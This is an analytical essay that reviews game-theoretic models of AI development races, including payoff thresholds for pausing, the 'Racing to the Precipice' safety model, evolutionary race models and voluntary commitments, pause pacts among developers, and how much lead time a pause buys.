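The LessWrong post calculates how likely catastrophe must be to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If somebody does, the winner either keeps control and benefits or loses control and causes a catastrophe for everyone. If its rival pauses, a developer would rather pause too than race when the chance of catastrophe is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad the catastrophe is. The threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning much more than this suggests, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

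This formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse loss does mean the developer must be more confident that its rival will pause. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and that the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is only as bad as winning is good, the developer should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will pause. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

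*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a similar condition for two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Finishing first is worth *A* and finishing second is worth *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to *x*. The advantage of accelerating is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and the slower country has a 25% chance, the advantage is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is less than 2, and a stag hunt if it is more.

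In this model, a country always does best to race against a racing rival, because the rival has already created all the danger and a second racer adds none. The authors acknowledge that strategies could change if it did. Their model is easy to extend by letting the second racer add a further cost of its own. With the same invented numbers, there are then four possibilities:

| | Second racer adds a cost below 2 | Second racer adds a cost above 2 |
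|---|---|---|
| **First racer creates a cost below 2** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer creates a cost above 2** | Stag hunt | Pausing is better whatever the rival does |

A bigger prize, or a bigger advantage from speed, raises the payoff of 2 and pushes developers towards the prisoner's dilemma. Greater fear of catastrophe pushes them away from it. But when a rival is certain to race, a developer's decision should depend only on how much danger the developer would add by racing too.

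The danger added by joining a rival's race is small if the first powerful system decides everything, as the LessWrong post assumes. It could be large if each racing developer's system might separately escape control, or if a lone racer would be careful but two close competitors would cut corners. Models with many levels of safety cover this second possibility in more detail. In the post's comments, its author accepts that if the losing developer's system can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be best whatever the rival does, provided the danger is high enough.

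Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is more dangerous, and winning less valuable, than advocates of racing believe. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a winner may not be able to dominate the others, and the payoff when both race to 1, because of the dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so any doubt about the rival would still favour racing. Their case therefore depends on their further claims that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. They consider it unrealistic that a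 rival would be certain to race whatever happens, and take no position on how to respond to one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does cover that case. In its model, two states may differ in how likely they are to win, and if a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Each threshold below, calculated from the paper's formulas, is how many times greater the harm from catastrophe must be than the benefit of winning before a state prefers to pause. The calculations use the paper's setting for low technological uncertainty and each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

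| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal chances, winner takes all** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Equal chances, 30% smaller winner's advantage** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Leader with a 90% chance, winner takes all** | Always pauses | 1.0 |
| **Laggard with a 10% chance, winner takes all** | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If both states think the catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, a strong leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The leader pauses even when its rival is certain to race, because it may still win, and if it wins after pausing there is no catastrophe. The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is therefore closer to careful, slower development. A developer that stopped completely would have no chance of winning, so in this model stopping would not reduce the danger from its rival.

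Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms and find a different reason for the leader to slow down. The danger comes from the gap between the leader's capability and a steadily rising level of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. At low risk the firms race. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing (slowing down) can occur in equilibrium. At high risk the firms can no longer both always race in equilibrium, because the leader would gain by pacing briefly even against a rival that always races. The rival adds no danger while it is catching up, so the leader trades part of its lead for a period of safety.

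Such a slowdown may lose the leader little even when racing would be better. In one of their examples at intermediate risk, a leader that holds back until a racing rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. The case for slowing down depends heavily on the assumption that only the most capable system is dangerous. If a careless follower's weaker system is also dangerous, the leader's restraint improves safety less.

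Developers may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both assume that the two sides judge the danger alike, and mention differing beliefs as a topic for future work. Suppose that a committed developer fears a catastrophe and has the payoffs of the stag hunt above, while its rival thinks the danger is small and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The rival will race whatever the committed developer does, so the committed developer's best reply is to race too, and this is the only equilibrium. If the committed developer instead has the payoffs of chicken, it pauses and the rival races. In both cases, the rival would still race even if the committed developer promised to pause and proved that it was keeping the promise, but evidence that persuaded the rival of the danger might change its choice.

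## How much safety a committed developer gives up in formal race models

In the games above, a developer can only pause or race, but most real choices are matters of degree, such as whether to test a model for three months or six. Formal race models let developers choose how careful to be, which makes it possible to calculate how much safety a committed developer gives up because its rival is reckless. The worked examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

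### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which measures how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI first.
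4. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety, so a winner with a safety of 0.6 causes a disaster 40% of the time. The losers' safety makes no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity.

Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

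A lead in this model is a difference in capability, measured in the same units as safety rather than in months. A team with a lead of 0.3 can be 0.3 safer than its rival and still tie. In the examples below, the leader wins ties.

### A committed leader and one rival

Suppose a committed developer has a lead of 0.3 over its only rival, both have an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. The committed developer would like to be completely safe, but then the rival could win by choosing any safety level below 0.7. How much safety the committed developer has to give up depends on whether the rival responds to incentives.

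A responsive rival cuts its safety only if winning that way is worth more to it than losing. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader's safety is 0.8, the rival has to cut its own to just under 0.5 to win. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the rival and losing is worth 0.4 (half of 0.8), so it cuts. If the leader's safety is 0.6, both are worth 0.3, and the rival has no reason to cut. In general, if the lead is Δ, the enmity is *e* and the leader's safety is *s*, the rival gets *s* − Δ by winning and (1 − *e*)*s* by losing, so it lets the leader win as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. In this example the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety and still win.

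Now suppose the rival is non-compliant and never takes precautions. The rival's score then equals its capability, so the leader wins only if its own safety is no greater than its lead. The leader cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. This is still its best response, because if it stayed at 0.6, the rival would win and disaster would be certain. A developer that had promised complete safety could keep its promise and still win only if its lead were at least 1.

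The table shows how the cost of facing a reckless rival depends on enmity when the lead is 0.3.

| Enmity | Leader's safety against a responsive rival | Leader's safety against a reckless rival | Added risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70 points |
| **0.5** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 points |
| **0.75** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 points |
| **1** | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

At an enmity of 1, a responsive rival gets nothing from losing, so it would accept any risk of disaster for a chance to win. The leader must then be as cautious about a responsive rival as about a reckless one. This calculation depends on the rival's enmity and not the leader's, so a friendlier leader still can't choose more safety if its rival hates to lose.

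Armstrong and colleagues give only the safest Nash equilibrium, in which the leader's safety is 0.6 and the responsive rival's is 0.3. Every outcome in which the leader's safety is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the rival's is 0.3 lower is also an equilibrium. For example, if the rival chooses 0.1, the leader's best response is 0.4, and the rival still prefers losing (worth 0.2) to cutting its safety further (worth less than 0.1). The rival loses in all these equilibria, but its payoff is 0.3 in the safest and 0.15 in the most dangerous. A laggard therefore has a reason to promise some safety of its own, and a leader that believes the promise can be safer too.

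If a committed developer is behind and the leading rival takes no precautions, disaster is certain whatever the committed developer does. If the rival instead leads by 0.1 and has a fixed safety of 0.4, the committed developer could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 70%. With an enmity of 0.5 it would do so, since winning is worth 0.3 and losing 0.2. With an enmity of 0.1, losing is worth 0.36, so it would let the rival win. In this model, a laggard that cuts its safety to win always makes disaster more likely, and it does so only because it minds losing.

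### Lowering enmity by sharing the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends this model by having the firms agree, before anyone has won, that the winner will donate a fixed share of any extremely large profits to good causes. This reduces both what the winner keeps and how much the other firms mind losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

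In the example above, suppose the firms pledge to donate half the prize and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.96, so the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 4%.

The pledge makes no difference against a rival that takes no precautions regardless of what others do, because the leader's safety then depends only on its lead. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. This makes it safe for each firm to sign, but it lets any single firm block the agreement by refusing.

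### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows which team will be ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everybody knows everyone's. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

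| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 80% | 86% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team knows every other team's capability, this is because more teams shrink the leader's average lead, which is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. That lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is consistent with the usual pattern. In that model,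 splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut its safety sharply, while one that doesn't know has to choose a safety level that suits the average race. If enmity and μ are both low, it can still be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

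These averages assume that every team responds to incentives. Suppose instead that one of two teams never takes precautions, every team's capability is public, and μ is 0.5. The reckless team is ahead half the time, and disaster is then certain. The overall risk is 92%, compared with 67% for two responsive teams with an enmity of 0.5 and 83% for two with an enmity of 1. A reckless rival therefore adds danger even at an enmity of 1, because it may be ahead.

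The finding on information does not carry over to every kind of race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In their model the race continues over time, and each firm paces because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. If a firm can hide its new models until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if this delay is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish a lack of it. The case for disclosing progress therefore depends a good deal on whether rivals would use the information to enforce a pause or only to judge how much safety to give up.

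### When safe development spreads

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players copy successful players instead of calculating a best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a population of 100 developers that race against each other in pairs.

In each round, a safe developer spends a small amount on safety and completes one step of development. An unsafe developer spends nothing on safety and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, and two that finish together share it. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. After the races, developers tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and occasionally one picks a strategy at random.

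The table shows approximate payoffs in a short race when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers get 100 each, and the other payoffs come from the paper's formulas, without the small costs and income during the race. Payoffs are per round, so a prize is worth more to a developer that reaches it sooner.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
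|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 100 | 240 | 120 | 0 |
| **60%** | 100 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| **70%** | 100 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| **90%** | 100 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

There are three regions:

- If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here, unsafe development spreads. Developers also earn more than they would if they were all safe.
- If it is between 33% and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% here, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
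- If it is above 78%, safe development spreads.

The upper threshold is the chance of disaster above which a safe developer does better than an unsafe one against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. At a 90% chance of disaster, safe developers average a payoff of 50 and unsafe ones 22.5. At 70%, safe developers still average 50, but unsafe ones average 67.5.

The top region should not reassure a committed developer facing one rival that is certain to be unsafe. The last two columns show that being unsafe has a higher payoff against such a rival even when the chance of disaster is 90%, because a safe developer never wins the prize. Safe development spreads at that level of risk only because safe developers meet each other often enough. Han and colleagues also tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, but in a short race it falls behind in the first round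 and never catches up.

With more than two teams in each race, the middle region grows and the region where safe development spreads disappears. This is because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

These payoffs depend on how much a safe developer that loses the race can earn from products it sells along the way. This income is larger relative to the prize in a version of the race that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) ran with human players and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran with language models. In that version, a developer whose rival is always unsafe does better by being safe once the chance of disaster exceeds about 92%. In Han and colleagues' very long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, safe development usually spreads by itself.

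The conclusion that unsafe development is best for everyone at low risk needs more caution, because "everyone" means only the developers. In a disaster, an unsafe developer loses its own earnings and nobody else is harmed. Han and colleagues report the same regions for short races when the racers share the harm, but that still leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a failed system could injure the public, finishing sooner would not justify a 20% chance of disaster.

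### Punishing unsafe rivals

A committed developer might try to slow its rival down instead of speeding up. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds to its race model developers that are always safe and punish any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. In practice, a developer might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing slows the rival, but it also takes time and effort, so the punisher slows down too.

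In the middle region, punishment makes unsafe development less common. It can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both of them, the unsafe developer never collects the prize. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe development at low risk, where the developers would earn more by taking the risk. Rewarding safe rivals by helping them go faster avoids this problem, but in the middle region it works better than punishment only when the reward is large and speeds up the recipient much more than it slows the giver.

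### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before a race, each of the two may offer to commit itself to safety, and the commitment binds them only if both agree. Nobody may punish a developer that refuses. The model has five strategies:

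| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Yes | Is safe if the rival commits too, otherwise unsafe |
| **Punisher** | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that breaks the commitment |
| **Always safe** | No | Is safe whatever the rival does |
| **Honest unsafe** | No | Is unsafe and never claimed otherwise |
| **Dishonest unsafe** | Yes | Is unsafe despite its promise |

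In the earlier table, when the chance of disaster is 60%, a developer that honestly refuses to commit gets 60 against one that is willing to, because the willing developer responds by being unsafe too. If it agreed and kept its word, it would get about 100, so it does better to agree even when nobody punishes refusal. But it would get 120 by agreeing and then breaking the commitment, so a penalty is needed to prevent that.

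In the paper's example of an efficient penalty, the offender's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the offender and wins. In the inefficient example, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0. The offender still wins but takes about three times as long, and some dishonest developers survive.

Honest unsafe developers dominate at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the middle region, and always-safe developers at higher risk. Compared with punishing every unsafe developer, the voluntary system suppresses less risk-taking when risk is low and produces more safety in much of the middle region, especially when punishment is inefficient.

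Instead of peers, an outside institution can punish developers, again only those that break a mutual commitment. No competitor then has to give up speed to punish, and none can leave punishing to others, as willing developers do under peer punishment. The results are similar, but halving the penalty weakens the improvement in the middle region.

A penalty for breaking promises does not make a developer safe if it openly refuses to promise safety. Refusal is unattractive because the other developer is ready to race. If a rival refuses anyway, the willing developer becomes unsafe and each gets a payoff of 60. Han and colleagues state that safety outcomes are similar if willing developers stay safe even without an agreement, but the captions of the figures they cite describe a different variation. The main version of the model therefore supports conditional commitments, and gives little reason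 to think that a company can persuade a determined refuser to be safe by acting safely on its own.

The model also assumes that developers always notice a breach by the next round. Real developers would have to rely on the uncertain warning signs described earlier, so they might punish an honest rival. Penalties deter dishonest signatories in this system, but a voluntary accord like the one the six companies signed at the White House has none.

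### Unequal influence

In the evolutionary models described so far, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives developers fixed networks of competitors. If every developer has the same number of competitors, the results barely change. If a few hubs compete with many others while most developers compete with only a few, unsafe development becomes much less common in short races.

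Hubs in short races tend to be safe themselves. One likely reason is that many neighbours copy a successful hub, so an unsafe hub soon has to compete with other unsafe developers, while a safe hub ends up surrounded by safe ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. Converting the hubs greatly reduced unsafe development in the rest of the population. In very long races, converting the single largest hub out of about a thousand developers was usually enough to make everyone safe.

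This effect depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races, so it does not necessarily show that one prominent committed developer can change an industry. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of competitors, the benefit of an unequal network almost vanished. The small group of frontier developers may also be closer to the equal networks, since most of them compete directly with each other. A safe hub changes other developers only if they copy successful ones, so it has no influence on a rival that will be unsafe whatever happens.

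### When a lead buys safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always lets the leader be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that whether a larger lead does so depends on how the laggard responds to being behind.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a powerful new technology. Each state's knowledge grows at random through three levels, and at the third the technology is perfectly safe. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or wait until it knows more. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that harms both states. Being ahead is valuable because it gives the leader time to learn, but only if the laggard also waits.

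Whether a laggard would rather gamble than wait can depend on enmity. In a simplified example, the laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of losing the race without a disaster. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, losing the race as a loss equal to enmity, and winning as no loss. If enmity is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 from gambling, so the laggard gambles. If enmity is 0.15, the expected loss is 0.15 from waiting and 0.175 from gambling, so it waits.

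According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard holds back when the competitors are only "moderately adversarial" or the laggard is "not very capable". The leader's advantage then makes the race safer, so the danger rises if the laggard catches up. If the competitors are highly adversarial and the laggard's technology has a good chance of working, the laggard gambles. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

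A committed leader therefore can't count on using its whole lead for safety work. If a non-compliant laggard will deploy whatever it has, each period the leader waits gives the laggard another chance to cause a disaster. A committed laggard can do more to help, because the leader has less reason to hurry if it is convinced that the laggard won't risk deploying an unsafe system.

Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this model. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state decides whether to deploy the most powerful version it can. If that version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits as well. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would deploy a version they had been holding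 back. Larger reductions in risk would still help. Stafford and colleagues look at the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so the danger could be greater if states fail to coordinate.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, notes that most models focus on winner-takes-all races. These models differ in who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it.

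| | Who can cause a disaster | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | The winner | Every team |
| **Han and colleagues, main version** | Each unsafe developer | That developer |
| **Stafford and colleagues, main version** | Either state, by deploying | Both states |

The strongest justification for giving up safety comes from the assumption that only the winner is dangerous, so beating a careless rival completely removes the danger from that rival. Suppose the rival has a fixed safety of 0.4 and the committed developer leads by 0.3. By lowering its safety to 0.7, the committed developer wins and cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 30%. But if the rival finishes its own system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. That is worse than the 40% chance if the committed developer had stayed completely safe and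 lost. Giving up safety reduces the total risk only if winning has at least a 29% chance of stopping the rival's system. In the models, this chance is 100%, but nobody has shown that the first company to build a powerful AI could stop the others.

When only the unsafe developer suffers, as in the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a committed developer has no safety reason to beat its rival. It matches an unsafe rival only to avoid losing the prize.

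In the models, the prize is also the same size however the winner behaved, but customers or insurers might reduce it for a winner that cut corners. In the earlier example, where the committed developer leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety of 0.9 instead of 0.6 if a rival that won by cutting corners would get only three quarters of the prize. The smaller prize would deter only a rival that responds to incentives.

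A government can regulate the reckless rival directly. None of the three models in the table includes a government that sets minimum standards, but Armstrong and colleagues' model is easy to extend. A leader facing a rival with a fixed level of safety can raise its own safety to that level plus its lead without losing the race. If a regulator forced the reckless rival to raise its safety from 0 to 0.2, the committed developer with a lead of 0.3 could raise its own from 0.3 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 50%. The regulator would not have to regulate the committed developer, but it would need authority over the rival, which may be in another country.

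## How many outsiders a partial agreement can survive

When no regulator has authority over every developer, an agreement to pause has to give each member its own reason to stay. Environmental treaties have the same problem, and the theory comes largely from environmental economics. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce, so countries can refuse to join and members can withdraw. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

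The main threat to these treaties is free riding. A country that burns less coal pays the whole cost, while every country benefits, so each would most like the others to cut back while it keeps burning coal. Similarly, a developer that keeps training is safer when its rivals stop building systems that might escape control.

### A pact of five developers

Suppose five developers are considering a pause. A developer that pauses loses 1 in sales and position, but makes all five safer, which is worth 0.3 to each of them. If *k* developers pause, each member of the pause gets 0.3*k* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3*k*. These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples that name no source.

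| Developers pausing | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| **2** | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **3** | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **4** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **5** | 0.5 | – |

Members gain only if at least four developers pause, so the pact survives one outsider and fails with two.

A pact of four is self-enforcing if its members stop pausing once the pact leaves them worse off than having no pact. If one member left, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. In a pact of five, a member gains by leaving, because the other four would keep pausing and the one that left would get 1.2 instead of 0.5. The pact therefore tends to settle at four members and one free rider, and every developer would rather be the free rider.

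If a pause among five developers can survive only one outsider, a non-compliant developer that will race whatever the others do is that outsider. The other four can still pause, but the pact will end if any one of them leaves.

Treaties often deal with free riding with a minimum-participation rule, under which obligations begin only once enough parties have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, could take effect only after 55 countries had joined, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. If the five developers agree that their pause starts only when all five have joined, a developer that stays out gets 0 and one that joins gets 0.5. Their combined gain rises from 2 to 2.5. But as with Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, one developer determined to stay out can block a pause that would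 have benefited the other four.

A developer that is only bargaining may not believe the others will follow the rule, either. If it stays out, the other four still do better by pausing than by giving up the pause, so they have a reason to drop the rule and pause without that developer. Barrett's second model addresses this problem by treating the treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly. A threatened punishment counts in this model only if the countries that must carry it out would not prefer to renegotiate.

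Both of Barrett's models suggest that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. The same happens in the example if there are 20 developers instead of five. Four members are still enough for a pause to benefit them, and a fifth would still rather stay out, so the pact settles at four members and 16 free riders. It achieves only 20% of the gain from a pause by all 20, compared with 80% when there were five developers. The small number of companies training frontier models is therefore one of the better reasons to think a pact among them could work.

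### When outsiders speed up

The example so far assumes that outsiders carry on as before. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied what happens when one country cuts its emissions and the others adjust. Total emissions fall by less than the country's own cut, because the others emit more. Total emissions can even rise if the countries go on to negotiate, because an early cut changes what each of them will settle for.

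Leakage is the share of the gain from restraint that is lost because outsiders speed up. Suppose it is 30% whenever any developer stays outside the pact. If four developers pause, each gains 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 in safety, which is less than the 1 it gives up by pausing, so the pact fails unless all five developers join. A pact of four holds only if leakage is no more than about 17%.

Leakage makes the full pact more stable if every developer responds to incentives. The fifth developer can no longer free ride, because the other four would stop pausing if it left. It stays because it gets 0.5 by staying and 0 by leaving. Leakage has no such benefit against a rival that will race regardless.

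*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free riding, a substitution effect and an income effect. Economists usually use the word "leakage" only for the substitution effect, in which polluting industries move to countries that have not cut emissions. The AI equivalent would be customers, investors and researchers moving from a paused company to its rival. The income effect can instead reduce emissions, because a country that grows richer may be willing to pay for cleaner air. A rival that wins customers from a paused company could likewise spend more on safety, though it would have no obligation to do so.

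Leakage can even be negative. Brandt (2013) finds that if a country knows more than others about the damage from pollution, its costly cut can convince them that the damage is high, so they cut more too. A developer's pause could have this effect if rivals believed it had seen something alarming in its own models. They would be less likely to follow if they thought it was pausing for publicity or because it had run short of chips.

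Members can also pay the last outsider to join. In the original example without leakage, the fifth developer gives up 0.7 by joining a pact of four, while the four gain 1.2 in total. If each of the four pays it 0.2, all five are better off. But each member would then prefer to be the developer that holds out for payment.

The alternative is to penalise outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Developers could likewise make separate agreements on protecting model weights, filtering biological requests and limiting training. A rival that refuses to limit training might still agree to protect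 its model weights, since it has its own reasons to fear theft.

### How much time a lead buys

If the members of a pause are ahead of an outsider, the pause keeps some value until the outsider catches up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the leading American companies are a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Other estimates of the Chinese gap vary with the measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap on 3 December 2026. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released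 the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

Raschka's figure covers only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The figure also measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which equals the lead only if the follower keeps up its pace.

Suppose three American companies lead. The second and third are two and three months behind the first, and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind the first. All four progress at the same speed until they pause.

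| Who pauses | Nearest outsider | Outsider catches the leader after | Outsider catches the weakest member after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First company** | Second company | 2 months | 2 months |
| **First and second** | Third company | 3 months | 1 month |
| **All three** | Chinese developer | 9 months | 6 months |

How long a pause can last depends on who the nearest outsider is, not directly on how many outsiders there are. Most of the benefit comes from the third company joining, which raises the limit from three months to nine. That company also has the strongest reason to leave, because the Chinese developer would overtake it three months before overtaking the first company. Scott Alexander proposes a joint pause by the leading labs as a fallback.

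The three companies could instead proceed at half speed, and the Chinese developer would catch the first of them after 18 months. By then they would have made nine months' progress, so either approach delays them by nine months in total. Slowing down spreads that delay over a longer period, during which researchers can study newer models.

A leading developer acting alone has less lead time to use. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research. Even so, Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026). That delay does not show that Anthropic was four months ahead, because a company can keep improving a model it has not released.

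*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a training delay that Dario Amodei revealed in an essay. Amodei also promised in the essay that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six such waits would total twelve weeks, which is close to the whole lead over American rivals that Amodei describes.

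The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median projections for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait for each model** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
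| **60- to 90-day wait for each model** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait from every frontier developer. Lifland projects that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A developer can therefore announce a delay of several weeks while giving up very little of its lead.

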